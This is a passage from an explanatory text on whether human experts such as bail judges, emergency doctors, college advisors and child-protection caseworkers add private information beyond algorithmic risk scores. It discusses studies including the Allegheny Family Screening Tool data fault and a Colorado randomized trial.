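In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 35% of people and the judges set it for 26%. Because these rates differ, a direct comparison mixes disagreement about the threshold for cash bail with any disagreement about who is riskier, as the emergency-room comparison did. Judges who ranked people exactly as the PSA does but used a higher threshold would also have imposed less unnecessary cash bail, so the result isn't evidence that the judges knew who was dangerous. It is good evidence that the recommendations were too strict, if unnecessary bail is considered a serious harm. An earlier analysis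 by Imai and colleagues similarly found the recommendations unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered very harmful.

The two studies also define a mistake differently. Angelova and colleagues count only misconduct by released people, while Ben-Michael and colleagues also count unnecessary bail. But when two decision-makers release the same number of people, each extra offender one of them releases takes the place of a harmless person who stays in jail. The decision-maker with the lower misconduct rate therefore also detains fewer people unnecessarily, and is better by both definitions.

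Some of the difference could still be real. The Dane County judges held proper hearings and had the police account, so they may have had more useful private information than judges who decided from a form. The mid-Atlantic city had also built its algorithm from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, which may have made it harder to outperform. No one has tested either explanation directly. One could lower the share of cases in which the PSA recommends cash bail to 26% and compare it with the judges again, but bounds that assume so little about missing outcomes seldom show which is better when release rates are equal.

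Whether the PSA improved judges' decisions is a separate question, and the Dane County study found that it did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and Dane County fits that pattern. Judges who saw the PSA changed their minds in few cases, so it could do little to help or harm.

A related trial in Utah may help separate these explanations. *Triage Score* (2026) describes the trial, in which judges in four counties received the PSA in some cases and not in others, as in Dane County. But the Utah judges made their first decision from paper files, with no live hearing. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other documents the judges read, so they can check what was in the file when a judge departed from the score.

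## Telling private information from noise in expert decisions

A judge who does worse than an algorithm may be misreading the criminal record, which both use, or she may read it well and then add noise. Her defendants' misconduct rate could be the same either way. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers build a second algorithm that predicts the judge's decisions instead of the defendants' behavior.

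### Comparing a judge with a model of her own decisions

The model learns from the judge's past decisions and the recorded facts of each case, and estimates how likely she is to release someone with a given record. It weighs the record the way she usually does, including her usual mistakes. Because it always gives the same estimate for the same record, it leaves out her mood that day and anything she noticed that isn't in the record.

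Researchers then simulate releasing people in order of the model's estimates until they reach the judge's release rate. Suppose the judge and her model each release 80 of 100 defendants and disagree about 16. She releases eight people whom the model would detain, and one of them offends. She detains eight whom the model would release, and three of them would have offended. The misconduct rate among the people she releases is 2.5 points lower than among those the model releases, which suggests that she had useful private information when she departed from her usual pattern. If instead three of the eight she released had offended, and only one of the eight she detained would have, she would have done better to follow her usual pattern every time, and her departures were mostly noise.

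Kleinberg and colleagues used the New York bail records to build a model that imitated the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves. They concluded that the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from private information. The comparison doesn't show what threw the judges off. They may have been swayed by mood, or given too much weight to a vivid detail such as the defendant's appearance. It also shows only the net effect of the judges' good and bad departures from the model. A judge could spot one real threat to a witness, misjudge three other defendants by their manner, and do worse than her model despite knowing something useful.

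In real court records, the three who would have offended are in jail, so their outcomes are missing. Filling in those outcomes from released people with the same records would again count the judge's private information against her, so a well-informed judge could appear to do worse than her model. The opposite error is also possible, because a judge without any private information can do better than a crude model by combining the recorded facts in ways the model did not capture.

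### Stronger and weaker judges

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes with the same extrapolation they had used for the algorithm. They split the judges into two groups and trained a model of each group's decisions. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm. All the others counted as "high-skill", a generous label because even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would qualify. The high-skill group heard about a fifth of the cases.

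The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. Both groups evidently interpreted the recorded facts similarly. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than an otherwise similar defendant with the same risk score who was not.

The misconduct rate under the weaker group of judges was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their model accounted for only 0.7 points of that gap, so these judges did worse than their model. The rate under the stronger group was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. Their model did no better than the algorithm, so these judges did better than their model.

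This result follows partly from the researchers' decision to group judges by performance. Once the two groups' models performed alike, the stronger group was almost certain to beat its model and the weaker group to do worse than its own. The similarity of the models is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that the stronger judges were simply better at reading criminal records. A few judges may also have been in the stronger group by luck, although judges' earlier results helped predict their later ones.

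Experience, party and legal training did not clearly predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this could easily be due to chance because several characteristics were tested.

### What the judges did with the rest of the report

The pretrial report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues coded these facts and estimated how each one changed a defendant's chance of release among similar defendants with the same risk score.

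| Fact in the report | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| No telephone number | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Any aggravating factor | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

The weaker judges reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They reacted less to violent charges and aggravating factors, which did predict it. Angelova and colleagues do not print their estimates of how well each fact predicted misconduct, so it is hard to say how much these habits worsened the judges' decisions. The +2.3 estimate holds constant whether the pretrial officer recommended an override, so it doesn't mean that a warning from the officer helped a defendant. Such a recommendation cut the chance of release by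 more than 20 points in both groups.

Facts that the weaker judges regularly misused probably account for only a small part of their shortfall. Adding the report's other facts to the model of these judges moved its misconduct rate from 0.7 to 1.0 points above the algorithm's, which leaves 2.5 points of their 3.5-point shortfall unexplained. The report contained nearly everything the judges knew, so most of the shortfall looks like inconsistency. The standard errors are around 0.6 points, so this division is rough.

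The same reasoning makes the stronger judges' success harder to explain, because the model they beat had most of the report's contents. They may have picked up details that were lost in the coding, such as the exact description of the charges.

Another possibility is that the stronger judges changed defendants' behavior. At the same risk score, they were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with someone such as a victim, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment kept some people out of trouble, these judges lowered the misconduct rate without predicting misconduct any better. They would still have needed to know who had a drug problem, so they may have used private information, but about what would help a defendant rather than how dangerous he was.

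The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same risk score, and their results were particularly poor among the defendants who paid it. The report didn't cover defendants' finances, so these judges were partly guessing what each defendant could afford. A wrong guess could free a risky defendant or jail a harmless one.

### After another defendant's violent arrest

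Some of the clearest evidence of noise comes from what judges did after an upsetting case. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a homicide, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that defendant, and the judge hearing the new case learns almost nothing from it about the other defendants on that week's list.

Over the next four shifts, judges released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often. The effect was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by up to about 12 points. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed on average, though the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance.

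Most of the additional detainees were people the algorithm rated as low-risk. Release rates dropped by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Useful information seems unlikely to produce that pattern and then disappear within a few days.

Angelova and colleagues also point out that misconduct among released defendants fell by only 0.1 points, as one would expect if judges were detaining the wrong people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even excellent selection would have had a small effect. If half of the additional people detained would have offended, the misconduct rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 points, which is less than the estimate's standard error of 2.5.

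### What the judges said

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how much each of 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to impose money bail. Stronger and weaker judges gave similar answers about facts the algorithm uses, such as prior convictions. Stronger judges were 19 percentage points less likely to put above-average weight on race and gender, and most of that difference came from race. They were 16 percentage points more likely to put above-average weight on a set of other personal factors, and most of that difference came from mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

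Both differences are borderline statistically significant, and people do not always know or admit what influences them. But the answers fit the court records, in which the stronger judges as a group used money bail less and ordered more drug and alcohol treatment. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, and giving them regular feedback about the people they released who went on to offend. Neither suggestion has been tested in this court.

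### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test for whether an expert uses information the algorithm lacks, and it doesn't require a model of the expert. They find pairs of cases that are identical in every fact the algorithm uses, then swap the expert's two decisions. If the expert knows nothing beyond those facts, the swap is as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. If swaps usually make them worse, the expert was using something else that helps predict the outcome.

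Here are five invented pairs of emergency patients. The two patients in each pair share the same nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford bleeding score. The doctor makes an error by admitting someone who turns out to be fine or sending home someone who has a bad outcome.

| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Errors as decided | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted, bad outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
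| B | Admitted, bad outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| C | Admitted, fine | Sent home, bad outcome | 2 | 0 |
| D | Admitted, bad outcome | Admitted, fine | 1 | 1 |
| E | Admitted, fine | Sent home, fine | 1 | 1 |

Swapping makes no difference in pair D, where the two decisions were the same, or in pair E, where the two outcomes were the same. The doctors got two of the remaining three pairs, A, B and C, right. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well half the time, so these five pairs provide no evidence of private information.

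In the real test, a computer swaps each pair's decisions with a probability of one half, counts the errors, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets that have as few errors as the real one. With 100 pairs of bleeding patients, only six pairs were informative. The doctors were right in five of them, and the p-value was 0.061. With 1,000 pairs, the doctors were right in 42 of 44 informative pairs. The chance of doing that well by coin toss is below one in ten billion.

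Each swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged, so the test neither penalizes doctors for admitting cautiously nor rewards them for it.

An algorithm might be able to use the doctors' extra information too. If doctors were reacting to another blood test result in the electronic record, for example, a better score could include it. The statistical test for extra information becomes harder to run as the algorithm uses more facts, because fewer patients match exactly. When Alur and colleagues paired almost everyone in their data, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly.

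### Informed but less accurate

The test compares only patients who look identical to the algorithm, so a doctor can pass it while paying too little attention to the score. Suppose 200 patients each have a low or a high score, and the doctor admits half of each group.

| | Doctor admits | Doctor sends home |
|---|---|---|
| **Low score** | 50 people, 8 bad outcomes | 50 people, 2 bad outcomes |
| **High score** | 50 people, 48 bad outcomes | 50 people, 42 bad outcomes |

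Within each row, the patients she admits are at greater risk, so she would easily pass the test with enough cases. Yet she is right about only 112 of the 200 patients, or 56%. A rule that admits everyone with a high score and nobody else also admits 100 people, and it is right 90% of the time.

This is why a judge can lose to a model of her own decisions and still have useful private information. She beats the model only if her departures from it do more good than harm, but she passes the swap test as long as she knows something relevant, even if she uses it badly.

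The test gives only a yes or no answer, but an institution would also want to know how much the expert's information is worth. A natural measure from decision theory is how much the best possible rule improves when it can use the expert's opinion as well as the score.

If all errors are equally bad, this doctor's opinion is worth nothing. The best rule is still to send home every low-score patient, because even those she would admit have only a 16% risk. But suppose missing a bad outcome is ten times as bad as a needless admission. Without her opinion, the best rule is to admit all 200 people, and 100 of those admissions are needless. With it, the hospital can send home the 50 low-score patients she considers safe. That avoids 48 needless admissions but misses two bad outcomes, which count as 20 needless admissions, so her opinion is worth the equivalent of 28. The value of private information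 therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the expert.

### When half of each pair is missing

Both patients in a pair need a recorded outcome. The emergency-room study largely met this requirement because patients sent home still appeared in the data if they died or returned to the hospital within 30 days.

Bail data can't meet this requirement because a pair is informative only if the judge released one defendant and detained the other, and we never observe what the detained defendant would have done if released. Recording a zero for detained defendants would treat them all as harmless. Using the outcomes of released defendants with the same record would assume that the judge knew nothing beyond that record.

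Researchers can instead compare the defendants whom different judges released, since their outcomes are known. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on defendants released by the most lenient New York judges and used it to predict how often the stricter judges' released defendants would offend. The stricter judges had detained more people with similar records. If private information had helped them pick out those likely to offend, the people they still released should have offended less often than predicted. They offended about as often as predicted, at every level of risk.

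This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for strict and lenient résumé screeners. It isn't conclusive, because the lenient judges may have had private information of their own. If they did, the people they released would also have been unusually safe, the predictions would have been too low, and the two effects could have canceled each other out.

### College advisors

Private information is also harder to tell from noise when the expert's decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to academic advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisors met with them. In a randomized trial, students assigned to these advisors got better grades and graduated more often than students with ordinary advisors. After each meeting, the advisors recorded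 which of 20 actions they had taken, such as telling a student to see an instructor.

The researchers paired students with similar backgrounds and swapped whether each had received a given action. They found that five of the 20 actions were significantly linked to later grades or re-enrollment. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so they estimate that two-thirds of the advisors' actions were "plausibly" targeted using information the algorithm lacked.

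Schechtman and colleagues count an advisor's action as expertly targeted only if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, and it helps more because of that choice. They prove that records of actions and outcomes can never establish this on their own. If students who get help with a degree plan earn high grades, the plan may have helped them, or advisors may have offered it to students who were already doing well, and the records could be identical in both cases.

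Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, probably because advisors were reaching students in trouble rather than because the advice was bad. The advisors' notes support this explanation. When they gave a reason for telling a student to make an appointment, it was usually that the student had missed one or never booked it. The notes also show why recommending a schedule predicted re-enrollment, because students who ask about next semester's classes mostly plan to return.

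The two-thirds figure is probably too high as an estimate of private information. It includes every use of the five actions, and advisors routinely recommended a schedule to most students. The researchers also matched students on facts known when they enrolled, such as high school grades. An advisor who reacted to last semester's failing grade would therefore seem to have private information, even though any early-warning system could use that grade. The researchers did not have access to the software's actual risk scores.

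The notes are better evidence for individual cases. One advisor arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult, a fact unlikely to be in any administrative file. Schechtman and colleagues found many such reasons, most of them rare, so it would be hard to capture them all by adding a few fields to a database.

### Admissions officers and a score that didn't sway them

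Some decisions have no agreed outcome to check them against. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these, admission to a selective American university. Officers there saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The score modeled the office's earlier decisions, since it was based on how likely the university would have been to admit similar people in the past.

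The researchers built two such models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, even when the scores were far apart.

The experiment doesn't require outcome data, so selective labels can't distort it, but it shows only that the officers didn't rely on the particular score they saw. They may have relied on essays and recommendation letters, which the models didn't use, and Lee and colleagues think they treated the score as one input among many. The experiment doesn't show whether the officers' own judgment was any good, because officers who ignored the score and admitted people at random would have produced the same result.

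## Child-protection caseworkers who see a wrong score

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw wrong scores because a software fault fed the county's algorithm wrong data about many families. In the admissions study, the scores differed because researchers had switched between two models at random. Researchers could later calculate the scores that the hotline staff should have seen, so they used the fault to study whether people override an algorithm more often when it has malfunctioned.

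### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports a concern about a child, hotline staff decide whether to screen in the call and send an investigator. The law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over many others. They have the caller's account and the family's official records, which can run to hundreds of items. Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to condense those records into one number, and still uses it, according to the county Department of Human Services' web page on the tool.

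The first version, which ran until November 2018, estimated the risk that a judge would remove a child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The software turned each risk into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest score across both risks and all children on the call.

If any child scored at least 18 for the risk of removal, the software flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approved. Supervisors make the final decision on every call after hearing the screener's recommendation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), so an override at this hotline usually involves two people. Staff often overrode the flag, investigating only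 61% of flagged calls between December 2016 and November 2018.

Only the screener and the supervisor see the score. Fortune (2023) reports that the county does not allow investigators, families or their attorneys to know it. This rule helps researchers, because the score can't directly influence what an investigator concludes.

The current version predicts only removal from the home. As the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described it in 2024, the software defaults to an investigation if the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 is in the household. It defaults to no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

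### Zeros in place of a family's history

The fault affected the score's inputs. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the algorithm might have treated a family with four earlier reports as having none. Many of these zeros may have occurred because programmers had set some calculations to search tables that receive their data only later in a case.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score staff had seen on each call with a score recalculated afterwards. A longer analysis with nearly the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) examined 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017 that had a score and left the decision to staff. The displayed score was right for only 22% of these calls. It was too low for 53% and too high for 24%, though usually by just a few points, and some flags were also wrong.

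| | Staff saw a flag | Staff saw no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Call should have had a flag** | 891 | 1,958 |
| **Call should not have had a flag** | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that staff should have seen were missing, but false flags were very rare. The accident is therefore far more informative about missing flags than about false ones.

No county could ethically plan this experiment, because it would mean showing staff false scores for children who might be in danger. The accident lets researchers compare two calls with the same displayed score when one of the scores is wrong. If staff follow the tool blindly, they will treat both calls alike.

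### How staff treated the wrong scores

In the 2020 analysis of 11,802 calls, staff investigated almost 60% of the calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15 when the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the other calls in that range. The investigations of underscored calls seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% of the investigations of the other calls. Staff investigated calls that deserved a flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

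For flags, the difference was smaller. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls but 57% of falsely flagged calls, so they followed the recommendation 9 percentage points less often when it was wrong. With about 41 false flags, chance alone could move this figure by 15 points in either direction.

Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to compare calls with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of investigation were 1.7 times as high as for a correctly scored call, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%. Among investigated calls, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were 2.8 times as high for calls with too low a score as for correctly scored ones.

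False flags seem to have had some influence on staff. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as for similar calls with correct scores, and these investigations led to services or a reopened case less often. With so few calls, neither result met the paper's strict standard for statistical significance. The researchers see a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. This is compatible with the earlier 9-point gap, because a false flag could make staff more likely to investigate than no flag would, but still influence them less than a correct flag.

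### Staff who hardly used the score

The difference between 60% and 30% does not by itself show that staff noticed errors and corrected them, because someone who never looked at the score could have produced it. Suppose a screener decides from the call and the family's records alone, and investigates 60% of the calls with a correct score of 16 and 30% of those with a correct score of 12. If the fault makes some of the 16s display as 12s, she will still investigate 60% of those calls and 30% of the calls that correctly display a 12.

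Some screeners may have judged calls before seeing the score, or without using it. In a February 2017 survey, only 39% said they always or almost always used the tool. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff, screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the score. But nearly three-quarters of those surveyed said they occasionally met a score that seemed wrong, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting technical staff, so at least some of them were looking for errors.

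Staff decisions changed after the tool arrived. The share of calls that staff investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Yet most of the deserved flags never appeared, and staff investigated calls with missing flags just as often as calls with visible ones. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most calls with missing flags still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. The tool probably influenced staff, but it is hard to say how much they relied on the particular number they saw.

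The Allegheny County Department of Human Services interprets the 2020 analysis as a sign that staff found the tool helpful without relying on it too much. That may be right, but the results would look similar if some staff relied on it heavily and others ignored it. When the software fails, ignoring the score protects children about as well as checking it carefully, but a screener who ignores it also gets no benefit when the software works.

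### Correcting an error without private information

Staff didn't need private information to outperform the faulty score. The fault affected the algorithm's inputs but not the family's records, which screeners could open themselves. A screener who found four earlier reports there and sent an investigator despite a score of 7 would have used only observable information, and a corrected database query would have made her override unnecessary. The caller's account, which the first version of the tool did not use, may also have helped her. Neither paper can separate the effect of the records from that of the caller's account.

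One result suggests that staff used information beyond the correct score. Among calls with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those displayed with a score that was too low, and those investigations more often led to services. A low score gives little reason to investigate, so staff must have been responding to something else about these families.

That could be private information, or staff may have given a long history more weight than the algorithm did. The fault replaced counts with zero, which changes nothing for a family whose count was already zero, so the errors probably fell mostly on families with longer records. Fogliato and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of the case.

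The recalculation could also have created part of the pattern. The researchers computed the correct scores afterwards, and some records had changed since the call. For example, staff might have learned that a different adult was the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation added worrying facts to a family's record, the recalculated score could be higher than the original even if the original was right at the time. The original scores for calls that led to investigations and services would then look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that such changes rarely affected the score much, and they attributed most of the serious errors to the zeros. But nobody has managed to reproduce the fault, so they could not separate the two causes exactly.

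### What the correct score leaves open

Even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate. If one child is later removed from home and another is not, the tool's first version would give the removed child the higher removal score about 70% of the time, a rate similar to that of the New York bail model. The removal score also tracks harm measured independently of the county's decisions. Children with a score of 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries 21 times as often as children with a score of 1, though such injuries were rare in both groups. Agreeing with the correctly calculated score is therefore a reasonable sign of good judgment, but staff could also have been right to disagree with it.

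What happened to the families is a better check, but the selective labels problem limits it to calls that staff investigated, so it can't confirm that closing a call despite a false flag was safe. Even for investigated calls the outcome is an imperfect measure, because another caseworker, the investigator, decides whether to offer services. The investigator didn't know the score but may have been influenced by the same long family history that influenced the screener.

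### Faults and ordinary mistakes

Overrides were a useful safeguard while the software was failing. If staff had been required to close every call below some cutoff, many families would not have been investigated because of a database error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also list conditions that probably helped: staff still had the original records and time to read them, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. A screener who has always worked with a score might be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

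However, an override corrects the decision on one call without repairing the software, so the next screener to see a wrong score has to notice it too. The county later gave staff a way to report surprising scores, and in 2019 it was developing automatic alerts for sudden changes in the data. Those measures could find a fault that affects thousands of calls much sooner than scattered overrides would.

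Mistakes in a working model are harder to catch. A screener can discover a missing record by comparing the score with the file. But if the model gives too much weight to, say, a parent's old drug treatment, every fact in the file will still be correct. To catch the mistake, she would have to estimate the treatment's importance more accurately than the model does, and formulas usually beat people at that kind of judgment. Success at catching zeros is therefore weak evidence that staff can improve on the score when the software works.

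The county's figures for the first version give some indication of how staff chose among calls, although they include many of the faulty scores.

| Displayed category | Calls investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |

The low-scoring calls that staff chose to investigate led to services almost as often as the flagged ones. This suggests that staff picked out the more worrying of the low-scoring calls, perhaps from what the caller had told them. But some of these scores were low only because of the fault, and the need for services is not the same as the risk of removal.

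There is no such evidence for the 39% of flagged calls that staff closed. The department says many of these calls involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. It adds that hospital records show these children do face a higher risk of serious injury. Staff may have misjudged the danger, or they may have thought a child-protection investigation was the wrong response to it.

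Records from before the tool existed give some reason for concern. Staff had closed about one in four of the calls that the model would have placed in its highest-risk group. In nine out of ten of those cases, someone reported the child again within two years, so the problems behind the calls had evidently continued. These closures were not overrides, since nobody had seen a score, and the county later stopped predicting repeat reports because they were not closely enough linked to serious harm.

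### What caseworkers say when they disagree

Records of decisions can't show what staff were thinking when they rejected a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by analyzing transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The usable recordings covered 41 meetings and 207 reports of maltreatment. As part of a randomized trial, only some teams could see a score. The score ran from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's, and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

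The teams spent about 12 minutes on a typical report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed what to do, and were supposed to look at the score only after that. This order protects their first judgment from a faulty score, but it also means they see the score when they have nearly made up their minds.

Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as useless. The screen showed the predicted share of children at each score who would leave home, which ranged from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. Caseworkers could have used those percentages to choose a cutoff for investigation, but no one discusses them in the transcripts.

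The caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, mostly as confirmation. If the score matched their decision, they said so and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score. If it didn't match, they usually looked for a reason the score was wrong.

They gave three kinds of reasons. Some said the algorithm put too much weight on the past, such as old concerns the agency had already investigated. Others thought it put too much weight on particular facts, especially parents' drinking. The third complaint was that it lacked context, such as whether the person making the report was trustworthy or whether a social worker was already helping the family.

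Some of these reasons pointed to real private information. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother. The algorithm did not use the current allegation, so the injury was something like Meehl's broken leg. Allegheny County included the current allegation in the second version of its own tool after staff asked for it.

Other explanations were guesses. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, but the algorithm didn't use parents' criminal records. Another team closed a report despite a score of 19, partly because the concerns about the parents were "from the past". Such scores are predictive largely because they reflect past problems, so that is a poor reason to dismiss one unless the family's situation has changed.

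Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered some cuts it couldn't explain. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to pass on a new allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between the score and the team's decision.

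The transcripts don't include what later happened to the children, so they can't show how often the teams were right. They do show that the caseworkers had explanations ready for almost any surprising score. They could have given the same explanations if the software had malfunctioned, as it did in Allegheny County, and rejected a faulty score without suspecting a fault.

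## Child-protection trials in which the decision changes the outcome

A caseworker may agree that a child is in danger but expect an investigation to do little good. A social worker might already visit the family every week, or the danger might come from something an investigator can't change. A caseworker who closes the report for that reason goes against a high risk score without disputing its prediction.

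Bail judges seldom have this problem. A defendant in jail can't skip court or get rearrested, so detention prevents whatever he would have done, and its benefit is as large as his risk. An investigation prevents only some of the harm to a child, and how much depends on the family:

benefit of a visit = P(harm without a visit) − P(harm after a visit)

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that a child-protection agency usually has to consider both how likely future harm is and whether its involvement would reduce that harm. Even a perfect risk score would provide only the likelihood of harm.

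### Four invented families

Suppose an agency receives reports about four kinds of family and can visit only two kinds. The table shows how many of every 100 children in each kind of family would be seriously harmed over the next year.

| Family | Score | Harmed without a visit | Harmed after a visit | Prevented by a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| **B** | 16 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
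| **C** | 9 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| **D** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Family A has a long record, but a social worker already visits every week, so an investigator would add little. Family C has a short record, but the mother's new partner has started hitting the child, and an investigator could help her get him out of the house.

An agency that chooses visits by score will visit A and B and prevent 8 cases of harm, while one that chooses them by benefit will visit B and C and prevent 16.

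A caseworker who overrides the score to visit C children instead of A children is therefore right, but anyone who checked her overrides against outcomes would think she had sent investigators to the wrong homes. Of every 100 A children she passes over, 40 come to harm, compared with 5 of every 100 C children she visits. If she followed the score, 38 of the A children and 15 of the C children would come to harm, a total of 53 instead of 45.

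Risk does limit the benefit of a visit. A visit to D can prevent at most 3 cases, however good the investigator is. An accurate low score is therefore a fairly good reason not to visit, but an accurate high score is a weaker reason to visit.

The problem with this defense of overrides is that it can be used for any closed report. A caseworker can always claim that a visit would not have helped, and what later happens to a family nobody visited can't prove her wrong.

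### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The teams that decided whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the children and no score for the rest.

About 170 workers took part, in teams of around six. Each team read out the new allegation, looked up the score if there was one, and talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged the workers to look at the score, but the workers were free to ignore it. The teams recorded a score in their notes for at least 73% of the cases that had one.

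The score predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. The chance of removal was less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. Nearly all its inputs came from records that the workers could look up themselves. It did not use the allegation that prompted the call, so the teams always had some information that the score left out.

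A family that came back to the county's attention during the trial stayed in its original group. Grimon and Mills contrast this with a concurrent trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which randomized teams by day. In that trial, a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next, which makes the groups harder to compare over time.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, beginning 30 days after the report. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their families.

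Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The 29% fall reported in the January 2025 abstract seems to come from only the children reported in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer. They had not planned that restriction in advance, so 21% is the safer figure.

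Grimon and Mills put more weight on a "harm index" that averages six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, some slightly weaker.

Much of the effect may come from a few children. The share whose harm index was in the top 1% of the whole sample fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children. Harm in this top group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, so 20 such children can change the average substantially. Reducing extreme harm may be what a child-protection agency wants from a tool, but depending on so few children makes the result more fragile than would be expected from a sample of 4,681.

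The randomization also had faults. The organization running the tool accidentally overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers dropped them. A later repair moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. When Grimon and Mills made the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the effect on the harm index shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. The two groups were otherwise well matched.

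### Different children with the same scores

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw the risk score. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and seeing the score barely changed that. Any effect the score had therefore did not come from sending investigators to high-scoring children.

An earlier draft of the Colorado study reported that teams with the score shifted slightly away from high-scoring children. That pattern came from 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool, and it disappeared once the researchers excluded those children.

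The law explains part of the flat rate. County workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and they should not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation isn't of abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children also resembled family A. In the year before the report, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

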